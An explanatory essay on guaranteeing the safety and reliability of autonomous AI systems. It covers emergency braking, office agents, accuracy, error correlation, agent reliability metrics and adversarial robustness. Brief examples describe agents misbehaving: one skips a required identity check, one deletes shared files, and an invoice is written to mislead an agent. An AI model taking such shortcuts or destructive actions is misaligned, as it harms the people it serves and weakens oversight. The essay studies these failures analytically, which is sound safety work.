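# Whether autonomous AI systems can be guaranteed robust and compliant, and how accuracy differs from measurability

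## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous AI system acts on the output of a learned model without a person approving each action. A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, which a training algorithm adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules it produces, and they can learn little about how the model will respond to a new input by inspecting its parameters. These systems brake cars, move goods around warehouses and carry out clerical work, often under laws or contracts that call for some assurance that they will behave acceptably. The form this assurance can take depends largely on what people mean by terms such as "specification", "failure" and "guarantee".

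### A braking system and an office agent

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is probably the most familiar example of an autonomous AI system on the road. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision with something in or near the car's path and works the brakes to prevent or soften the crash. In a typical design, a camera, sometimes together with a radar, captures the scene many times a second. A pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks each place in an image where it finds a person and gives it a score. Conventional software then estimates the person's distance and how fast the gap is closing, and applies the brakes when the time left before impact drops below a limit. The driver remains in charge of everything else, so a car with AEB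 is far from self-driving. But the braking is autonomous, because a car at 70 km/h covers about 19 metres every second, which leaves no time to ask for the driver's approval. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that something is acceptably safe) for the learned component of one such system.

A software agent for office work acts on records instead of brakes. Suppose a company tells one to pay this month's supplier invoices. The software around the agent passes the instruction to a large language model, a model that produces text, along with a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs a request to open the mailbox, and the software carries it out and returns the result as more text. This loop repeats as the model reads an invoice, looks up the purchase order, enters the amount and schedules the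 payment, until it outputs that the task is finished. Nobody approves the individual steps, so if the model misreads an account number in the second step, the payment in the last step still uses the wrong number. The agent can take as many kinds of action as its tools allow, in orders that no designer listed in advance, whereas the brake has one kind of action and a fraction of a second in which to take it.

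### Why a learned component has no written specification

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for someone to check. Ordinary safety engineering starts from one. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each is, choose safeguards, and write down what the system and each component must do. They then build the system and test it against the specification. This approach has an impressive record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) cites the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, at which a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

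An engineer can write the requirement for an anti-lock brake as a rule about wheel speed and brake pressure. The obvious rule for a pedestrian detector is "mark every pedestrian", but it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter, a child half hidden by a parked van, or a life-size figure on a bus-stop poster. People decide such cases easily, but nobody can write the answer as a condition on pixels. Following earlier work, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call "pedestrian" an "inherently unspecifiable concept" in their University of York survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*.

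Developers therefore supply examples instead of a rule. The National Academies committee said that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible camera image, let alone every image paired with every laser scanner reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that for an input between two training examples, the right output lies between their labels and the model will produce it. Examples also contain accidental patterns. The committee described a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, which nothing in the training pictures ruled out.

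The labels themselves can be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time on average. Street scenes may well be easier to label than web pages, so this figure does not transfer to them, but any inconsistency in human labels still limits how definite a detector can be.

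Shahbeigi and Hawkins see partial specification as a way forward. Engineers can write down some properties that any acceptable detector must have, for instance by describing a pedestrian as a jointed wire figure that moves in certain ways, and let the detector learn the rest from data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins don't settle how much partial specification is enough, and they expect monitoring during operation to cover what it omits.

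The whole car is easier to specify than its detector. For pedestrians, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the vehicle to warn the driver and brake so that it does not hit a test mannequin under set procedures and conditions. A separate clause limits braking when there is nothing to brake for. Any competent test track can check both requirements. The regulation can be this precise because it replaces the pedestrian with a mannequin built to specifications elsewhere in the code, so passing the test doesn't by itself show that the car will avoid hitting people.

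The office agent's instruction is also a kind of specification, but a loose one. "Pay this month's invoices" leaves unstated that the agent should not pay the same invoice twice, or pay one that looks forged. The company can turn some of this into checkable rules, such as no payment to an account missing from the approved list and no payment above a limit. "Looks forged" is hard to turn into a checkable rule for the same reason that "pedestrian" is.

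### Operating domain and failure

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The pedestrian requirement in Standard No. 127 is tied to narrow conditions. It applies at speeds above 10 and below 73 km/h, and testing takes place on a dry, smooth surface, between 0 and 40 °C, with no rain or fog and with clean sensors. The light must be either daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux, which excludes dusk and most streets with working lamps. Drivers presumably expect their brakes to work on those streets too. The legal test conditions therefore differ from the operating domain that a maker or driver has in mind, and evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

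The training data cover a third set of conditions, which may match neither. The committee's summary describes the operational domain (its term) as the domain the training data cover, but the engineering chapter lists gaps in that coverage as a source of error. The chapter's usage is more helpful because it lets someone ask whether the data cover what the maker has promised.

A system can also leave its domain without warning. The National Academies committee described a detector that would use satellite positioning and a camera to check, for example, that a car is on a motorway in daylight and good weather, and would prevent the system from operating otherwise. If the detector contains a learned component, it will also make errors. Even inside the domain, a public road is what the committee called an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing. An office inbox is also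 an open world, because anyone with the address can send it something new.

A failure is an event in which a system inside its operating domain does not behave as its specification requires. Where the specification is vague, it is therefore also unclear whether a failure has occurred. A component can make an error without the system failing. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian in one image and find her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, with no effect on the braking. A system can also fail when no part is broken. The international standard ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as designed but the situation exceeds what the design can handle.

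The brake can fail by not stopping for a person or by stopping hard for a steel plate in the road. Lowering the detector's threshold to reduce the first kind of failure usually increases the second. A crash in fog doesn't count as a failure under Standard No. 127, because fog is outside the conditions the standard covers. Narrowing those conditions makes a guarantee easier to give, but the guarantee then protects the person in the road in fewer situations.

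### What people mean by "guarantee"

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a specification under stated assumptions. For the braking system it could read: "At every speed between 10 and 73 km/h, the car stops before reaching any pedestrian whom the detector correctly reports at least 40 metres ahead, assuming a dry road and working brakes." This allows no exceptions under its assumptions. Formal guarantees often assume the hardest part of the problem, and this one assumes that the detector reports correctly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that verification tools give guarantees but scale badly, and that they often cannot handle properties of meaning, such as whether an image contains a person, because these have no analytical form. For the very large models inside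 office agents, the National Academies committee judged it infeasible to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees.

A statistician would offer a statistical guarantee, which is an upper bound on a failure probability that holds with a stated confidence under stated sampling assumptions. For example: "With 95 percent confidence, the system fails to stop in time in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, provided that future encounters are like those sampled." Unlike the proof, this guarantee covers the detector, the brakes and the road together, but it allows some failures and does not identify which encounters will produce them. The proviso concerns the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use. Profiles change; a car maker may, for example, sample encounters in one climate and sell the car in another.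 The National Academies committee remarked that statistical guarantees for learned models exist but make assumptions that do not hold in practice.

In law and commerce, a guarantee is a promise that settles who is responsible for a failure and who pays for it. For example, a manufacturer might warrant that a car meets Standard No. 127 and promise to repair it free of charge if it does not. The manufacturer can make this promise in good faith with a great deal of evidence or very little. A declaration that a product conforms to the EU's AI Act is the same kind of promise.

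Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the United States shows how much a commitment can differ from performance. In 2016, twenty car makers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported on 2 December 2026 that they had met the last target (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). The pledge required little of these systems. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The tests involved another vehicle, not a pedestrian. Many current systems perform much better.

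Eight days earlier, however, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had proposed postponing the stricter Standard No. 127 from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The car makers kept their promise in full, but this did not establish whether their cars would stop for someone crossing a dark road.

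### The gap between 97 percent and one in a billion

The best vision model cited by the National Academies committee classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The committee gives an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common baseline for a safety-critical system with such a component. The model's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that baseline, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

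The comparison is rough. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper, and elsewhere the committee used 95 percent. The accuracy figure and the failure rate also measure different things. ImageNet accuracy is a share of photographs, while 10⁻⁹ is how often a safety function may fail, and the committee did not state whether it meant per hour, per use or something else. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. A detector that was wrong on 3 percent of them would make 3,240 errors an hour, nearly all of them harmless because the road was empty or the detector got the next image right. So nobody can work out a crash rate from a benchmark score, and the factor of 30 million should not be taken literally. The existence of a gap is harder to dispute, given what the regulator found when it tested 2025 cars.

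In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. If a system is 97 percent accurate on average, its errors may be spread thinly over all images or concentrated on images of people in dark clothing at night. Training tends to produce the second pattern, because the easiest way for a learning algorithm to lower its overall error is to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones.

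The committee's work describes the situation at the end of 2024 and covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It did not focus on purely digital systems, so its conclusions apply to the office agent only by analogy. Models have improved a great deal since then, so any claim the committee made about what they cannot do needs checking against newer evidence. The argument about specifications does not depend on the accuracy figure and has held up better.

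The committee proposes designing systems that are safer than their parts. Engineers can add a radar or a laser scanner that works when the camera does not, or have the car slow down whenever the detector reports high uncertainty. *Safety*, a textbook chapter, likewise advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component. If each of six detectors missed 3 percent of pedestrians, and their misses were independent, the six together would miss fewer than one pedestrian in a billion. But fog degrades cameras and laser scanners at the same time, and detectors trained on similar data tend to miss similar people. Engineers who take this approach therefore have to prove that several components fail independently, rather than that one component is accurate.

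The equivalent for the office agent is a payment program that refuses any transfer to an account not on the approved list, whatever the language model outputs. An auditor can verify this refusal by reading a short piece of ordinary code, but that does not establish whether the agent pays the right supplier on the list or the right amount.

The question about autonomous systems has two parts: whether engineers can build a system that meets a requirement, and whether anyone can show that it does. The answers can differ. For example, a braking system might fail only once in a billion encounters, but its maker might have no feasible test to distinguish it from one that fails a thousand times as often.

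## Accuracy, or how often outputs are right

Developers usually report a learned model's performance as its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct on a given set or distribution of inputs. They measure it by running the model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training and dividing the number of correct outputs by the number of examples. A detector that gets 9,700 of 10,000 test images right is 97 percent accurate on those images.

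This calculation gives every test image equal weight, although drivers meet some kinds of scene far more often than others. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 percent of daytime images and 5 percent of night-time images. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 97 percent. It would be 98.6 percent for a commuter who does nine-tenths of her driving by day, and 95.8 percent for a taxi driver who does four-fifths of his at night. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs it was measured on.

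### Accuracy in use and failure on demand

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build the operational profile into their definition of error. They assume a function f that gives the right output for every input x, and a profile O(x), the probability that x is the input the system receives. The error of a network N is then:

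G(N) = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x), summed over all possible inputs x

The term 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] equals 1 when the network's output differs from the correct output and 0 otherwise. Accuracy in use is 1 − G(N). Nobody can compute this sum over all possible camera images, so developers estimate it from a sample, and the estimate is only as good as the sample's match to the profile.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that G(N) is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand, a measure that safety engineers already use. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines it as the expected probability that a system fails on a random demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. For a network, a random demand is an input x picked with probability O(x). G(N) adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, so it equals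 the probability of picking an input on which the network fails.

The equivalence depends on treating every input as a demand and every wrong output as a failure. Neither holds for single camera frames, since an empty road doesn't require braking and one missed frame rarely matters. An engineer can make the formula apply by letting x stand for a whole encounter with a pedestrian, perhaps several seconds of video, but then a test on separate photographs no longer estimates G(N).

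### Where the errors come from

Bensalem and colleagues split the error into three parts that add up to G(N):

- **Estimation error** is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, meaning the same layout of layers but different parameter values. Engineers reduce it by training better.
- **Approximation error** is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind. Engineers reduce it by choosing a more suitable architecture.
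- **Bayes error** is the error that remains even for the best possible classifier. No amount of training removes it.

If a detector's 3 percent error consisted of, for example, 1.5 points of estimation error, 0.5 points of approximation error and 1 point of Bayes error, better training alone could not bring it below 1.5 percent. Developers see only the total, because nobody knows how well the best network or the best classifier would do.

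Bayes error arises when the same input can carry different labels, as when one person calls a blurred shape a pedestrian and another calls it a post. This fits awkwardly with the definition of G(N), because if f gave one right answer for every image, a classifier identical to f would make no errors and the Bayes error would be zero. The Bayes error is above zero only where the input or the labelling rule allows more than one answer, so that the "right" output is a matter of probability. Bensalem and colleagues note that developers can lower it when they collect and prepare data. For example, a sharper camera might show whether the shape is a person or a post, and a clearer labelling rule might settle what counts as a pedestrian.

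The stated goal of this work is to reduce the three parts to zero. But Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because people find failures in learned models so easily. They also say that accuracy can conflict with other goals, such as robustness.

### From wrong frames to a missed pedestrian

Some errors will remain, so a safety engineer needs to know how often they add up to harm. In a hypothetical car, a detector processes 10 frames a second and is wrong on 3 percent of them. If a pedestrian is in view for an hour and every error is a miss, the detector misses her in about 1,080 of 36,000 frames. Harm follows only if it misses her in nine frames in a row, which takes 0.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 km/h to travel about 17 metres.

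If the errors are independent, the probability of missing her in nine given frames is 0.03⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying by the 36,000 frames at which such a run could start gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. That is below the National Academies committee's baseline of one in a billion, so a mediocre detector now seems extremely safe even though its accuracy has not improved.

This result depends on the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so if the detector misses a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. If the overall error rate stays at 3 percent but the chance that one miss immediately follows another is q, there are about 1,080 × (1 − q) separate runs of misses an hour, and each has a q⁸ probability of lasting at least nine frames.

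| Chance that a miss follows a miss (q) | Accuracy on single frames | Runs of nine or more misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (independent errors) | 97 percent | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 percent | 97 percent | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 percent | 97 percent | 2 |

The bottom row is about three billion times worse than the top row at the same accuracy. Even this model is optimistic, because it accounts only for the effect of the previous frame, while fog or a dirty lens can last for minutes.

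Research on driving systems supports the concern. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes overestimates of distance as likely to be positively correlated when they are adjacent in time. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect throughout. The 75 percent threshold is specific to that simulation, but the result shows how a detector's average performance can improve without making the car safer.

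A maker who wants to infer the risk of harm from single-frame error rates therefore needs a separate account of how errors cluster. *The missing link* (2021), a proposed safety case for perception components, supplies one with a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence in terms of the probabilities of errors in single frames. In one example, the component repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, and the car misjudges that vehicle's speed and then makes a dangerous left turn. The formula can change with the driving conditions, because they affect how the errors are related.

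Arguments that rely on combining several sensors need a similar assumption. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that dangerous mistakes by any two of its sensing systems are approximately independent. According to Bensalem and colleagues, an average error rate for the model is enough if a perception failure is uncorrelated with failures elsewhere in the system. If correlation is likely, they recommend a statement about the error on the current input, which is much harder to provide.

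### What a single figure leaves out

An accuracy figure can also be high because the difficult cases are rare. If one frame in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone is 99 percent accurate. Developers usually notice a failure this obvious and report accuracy for each class separately, but the same problem recurs within each class. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, missing every wheelchair user lowers a detector's accuracy on pedestrians by only a tenth of a percentage point.

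The formula for G(N) also counts every error equally, whether it is a missed danger or a false alarm. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calls these safety-critical misses and ghosts. Two detectors could each make 30 errors in 1,000 frames, one with 29 misses and 1 ghost, the other with 1 miss and 29 ghosts. They would have the same accuracy but very different effects on the people in front of the car and behind it. An engineer can replace the 0 or 1 in the formula with a penalty for each kind of error, but someone then has to decide how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one collision.

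The harm from errors varies even more when a system can take many kinds of action. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine two file-management agents, each 80 percent accurate. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes a person a few seconds to fix. The other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive twice and once overwrites a configuration file, which engineers then spend hours rebuilding.

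How often a component's error causes a system failure depends on the rest of the system and on the situation. In the highway model of *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), only 19.9 percent of severe perception errors can cause the vehicle to fail, since many occur when no dangerous situation is present. The model assumes that the miss rate does not depend on speed, which may not quite hold in practice. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accident risk depended mainly on the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the sensors report. Perception failures had little effect because they were rare and had to coincide with a policy failure on the same hazard. This conclusion would be weaker for a detector that failed more often than the simulated one.

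For the office agent, small error rates can instead add up, because a mistake in an early step carries through to the payment. If paying an invoice takes 20 steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake makes the payment wrong, then about 82 percent of payments are correct, again assuming errors are independent.

### Tasks without one right answer

All of these calculations assume that f exists, so that an output is either right or wrong. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that many agent tasks don't meet this condition. They criticise the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and providers to declare that accuracy. They accept that accuracy suits image classifiers and credit-scoring models, because developers can check the outputs against labelled pictures or what borrowers later did. But an agent that allocates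 scarce housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, equity and local policy priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct. They add that measuring consistency has the same problem, because in practice people measure it as the variation of accuracy or robustness scores over time.

A housing authority could define accuracy by setting its own criteria. It might award points for income, household size and time on the waiting list, and count an allocation as correct if it follows the points. Accuracy then means agreement with the authority's formula, and the argument about equity becomes an argument about how to choose the points. But if the points settle every case, a short conventional program can do the allocation. The authority would want a learned agent mainly for the judgements that the points leave open, and it has no set of correct answers to check those against.

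The reply works better for clerical tasks, since an invoice usually has one right amount and one right account. Even the housing agent can be plainly wrong, for instance by assigning the same flat twice. So Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is strongest against a single accuracy figure for a whole task that mixes factual steps with contested choices.

Correct answer keys are also hard to write. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as changes to an airline booking. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and colleagues, who found wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or other errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* results page for the original tasks lists that agent's accuracy as 51.6 percent. For the 26 remaining tasks, Princeton lists 67.7 percent. If both figures come from the same runs,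 the agent was marked correct on only about a third of the faulty tasks, and some of the work marked wrong there may have been correct.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer service agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so a test that checks only the final booking counts this as a success. But the same shortcut would let anyone who guessed a reference change someone else's booking.

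The other term in the formula, O(x), is no easier to determine. Rabanser and colleagues observe that agents encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. There is therefore no fixed distribution of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. They conclude that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, does not yet transfer to agents.

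### How far reliability follows accuracy

They instead offer twelve measurements, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here means how often an agent breaks stated rules and how much harm results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, changed data formats, and asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

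Their measure of outcome consistency shows how these quantities can differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, two agents could both have 60 percent accuracy. If one solves the same 60 percent of tasks every time, it scores 1. If the other has a 60 percent chance of solving each task, it scores 0.04 over many attempts. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but couldn't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

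Across the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability, the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent with 27.6 percent accuracy has a reliability of 0.76, higher than the 0.73 of another agent with 52.8 percent accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

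The two scales are built differently, so comparing them requires care. An agent that fails the same way every time gets a perfect consistency score, and the least accurate agent in the table has a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than all but four of the others. Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under disturbance to its ordinary accuracy, so an inaccurate agent can score well on that too. Both definitions raise the lowest reliability scores, which makes the range look narrow. Accuracy and reliability are still clearly related, since the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable.

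The most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent, scored 0.54 for discrimination, which is the chance that an agent states higher confidence in a task it solved than in one it failed. Guessing would score about 0.5, so this agent's stated confidence would do little to help a company choose which cases to send to a human reviewer. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, has improved in recent models, but it does not solve this problem. An agent that is 80 percent confident about everything and right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives no warning of any particular mistake. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error that matters most when an agent pays invoices.

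Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that separate measures of reliability will be redundant once agents are accurate enough. They agree that an agent with 100 percent accuracy is automatically consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that level, and that two equally accurate agents that fall short of it can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability would stop mattering somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy. They did not expect agents based on language models to get there. Both the threshold and the forecast are judgements rather than results, and the right threshold surely depends on the task. For a company that pays 100,000 invoices a year, 99.9 percent accuracy still means 100 wrong payments, and how tolerable that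 is depends on whether the errors are misspelt references or transfers to a fraudster.

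## Robustness under changed conditions and attack

An accuracy figure holds for the conditions under which it was measured, and those conditions change. Snow may cover the road, a supplier may redesign its invoices, or a fraudster may write an invoice to mislead the agent reading it. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving acceptably when inputs, conditions or components change.

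### What a robustness claim has to name

A model is commonly called robust if small changes in its input cause small changes in its output. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) show in *Lost in Vagueness* that this definition settles very little by itself, because which changes count, which outputs have to stay stable, and how stable all depend on the use. A claim of robustness therefore has to name the performance that should persist ("robustness of what"), the changes it should survive ("robustness to what") and the loss that users can tolerate.

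A checkable claim for the braking system might be that the share of pedestrians the detector finds falls by at most 2 percentage points when image brightness changes by up to 20 percent. These brightness changes are the perturbation set, the exact set of changes that a robustness claim covers. The claim "the detector is robust" doesn't specify one, so a tester could confirm it with a faint change or refute it by covering the lens. Tamponi and colleagues cite a technical report, adopted as a European standard, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, but no system meets that description if it is taken literally.

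The choice of behaviour matters as much. If snow made the detector report people who weren't there, the car would brake unnecessarily, but the detector could still find every real pedestrian and so satisfy the claim above.

Robustness to one set of changes may not extend to another. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, researchers trained a model on altered scenes and tested it on new tasks. The model scored 96.3 percent when they put obstacles in the robot's path and 20.8 percent when they shifted the camera's calibration. Its average of 70.1 percent is a poor guide to its performance under either change.

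### Around one input and across a domain

Most mathematical work starts with a single input x. By the usual definition, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) sets out, a network f is locally robust at x if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class f(x′) = class f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers often measure the size as the largest change in any one pixel value, and set ε to 8/255. Each colour value in the image can then move up or down by 8 of its 256 levels, which people hardly notice. Other sets of allowed changes suit other purposes. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of requiring a classifier to recognise a car in a picture rotated by 5 degrees.

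The formula doesn't require the class to be correct, so a detector that never reports anyone is locally robust everywhere. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore call a classifier "astute" at an input if its output is correct and stays the same for nearby inputs. Robust accuracy, the figure most studies report, is the share of inputs at which a classifier is astute.

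Local robustness concerns one picture and its near neighbours. Global robustness concerns every pair of neighbouring inputs in a domain, but no useful classifier could put every such pair in the same class. Someone could turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road in steps no larger than ε. The class has to change at some step, so the pictures just before and after that step are neighbours with different classes.

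Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, avoid this by requiring agreement only where the network is confident about both inputs:

for all x and x′ in the domain, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at both exceeds a threshold, then class f(x′) = class f(x)

One proposal is that a person could inspect the low-confidence cases. That would work for processing invoices, but a self-driving car about to hit someone can't wait for a review, so it needs an automatic rule for such cases.

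Checking global robustness is much harder because the checker has to compare pairs of inputs across the whole domain. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier tools could handle networks of about 15 neurons, and theirs can handle a layer of 500. Image detectors are far larger. As *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, people commonly estimate global robustness from local robustness around a set of inputs, so the estimate depends on which inputs they pick.

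### Noise, snow, attacks and faults

Four kinds of change can affect the braking system, and they call for different tests.

Random noise comes from the camera's electronics, which alter each pixel slightly regardless of the scene. An engineer can describe this noise with a formula and use it to generate thousands of noisy copies of every test picture.

Snow is a shift in conditions that changes the whole image in a coordinated way. It hides kerbs, brightens the background and leads people to wear bulkier clothes. Nobody has a formula for these combined changes, so testers need real or simulated snow. A shift can also expose an accidental pattern that the model learned in training, like the bear classifier's reliance on snowy backgrounds. A pedestrian detector that relied on grey pavement could fail when the pavement turned white.

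An attacker searches for a change that makes the detector fail, such as a pattern to print on a jacket. The pattern might never occur by chance, so even years of ordinary driving might not reveal the weakness.

A component fault changes the system itself. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness as the difference in a system's correctness before and after a disturbance to any of its machine-learning components, including the software framework. The same comparison works for hardware. If a car's camera freezes and keeps sending its last frame, the detector may still read the sharp image correctly, but the car has moved since the image was taken. The acceptable response may then be to warn the driver and switch the function off. Under AESIA's guide, systems should likewise be able to stop in a controlled way when their robustness cannot be assured.

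### Average case and worst case

For noise and weather, an engineer mainly wants to know how often the system fails over the changes that are likely to occur. For an attack, what matters is whether any change in the perturbation set causes a failure, because the attacker will look for it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the worst-case measure as an expected loss:

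E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Δ is the perturbation set, y is the correct label, and L is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. E is the average over inputs. For average-case robustness, an engineer replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.

Failure rates under random noise and under attack can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, a test might use 1,000 pictures of pedestrians and a million possible noise patterns. On each of 900 pictures, exactly one pattern makes detector A fail, and A never fails on the rest. Detector B fails on 50 pictures whatever the noise, and never on the other 950. With random noise, A fails less than once in a million trials and B fails 5 percent of the time. If an attacker chooses the pattern for each picture, A fails on 90 percent of the pictures and B still fails on 5 percent.

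Real models show the same reversal. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built ΔCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. They used adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly searches for the change to an image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and places, a standard CLIP model got 71.7 percent right and ΔCLIP 63.3 percent. When the researchers attacked the same pictures, the standard model fell to zero and ΔCLIP to 42.9 percent. ΔCLIP also did better on unattacked sketches, so neither model is better under every natural shift.

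### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gave evidence that accuracy and worst-case robustness might conflict. It compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent roughly halves the change to an image needed to cause an error.

Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation using an artificial problem. Every input has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9 percent of the time.

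If an attacker shifts every feature by up to 0.06, the average of the weak features can move from 0.03 to −0.03 for a positive label, and a classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong. The same shift cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error of at most e has a robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p). With p at 95 percent, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack. The strong feature is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, so a classifier that errs on only 1 percent of all inputs must get at least four-fifths of that 5 percent right by following the weak features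 instead. The attacker can make the other 95 percent of inputs look just like that 5 percent, with the weak features now pointing to the wrong answer. The classifier still follows the weak features, so it is right on at most a fifth of the altered inputs. Extra data cannot help, because the limit comes from the problem itself.

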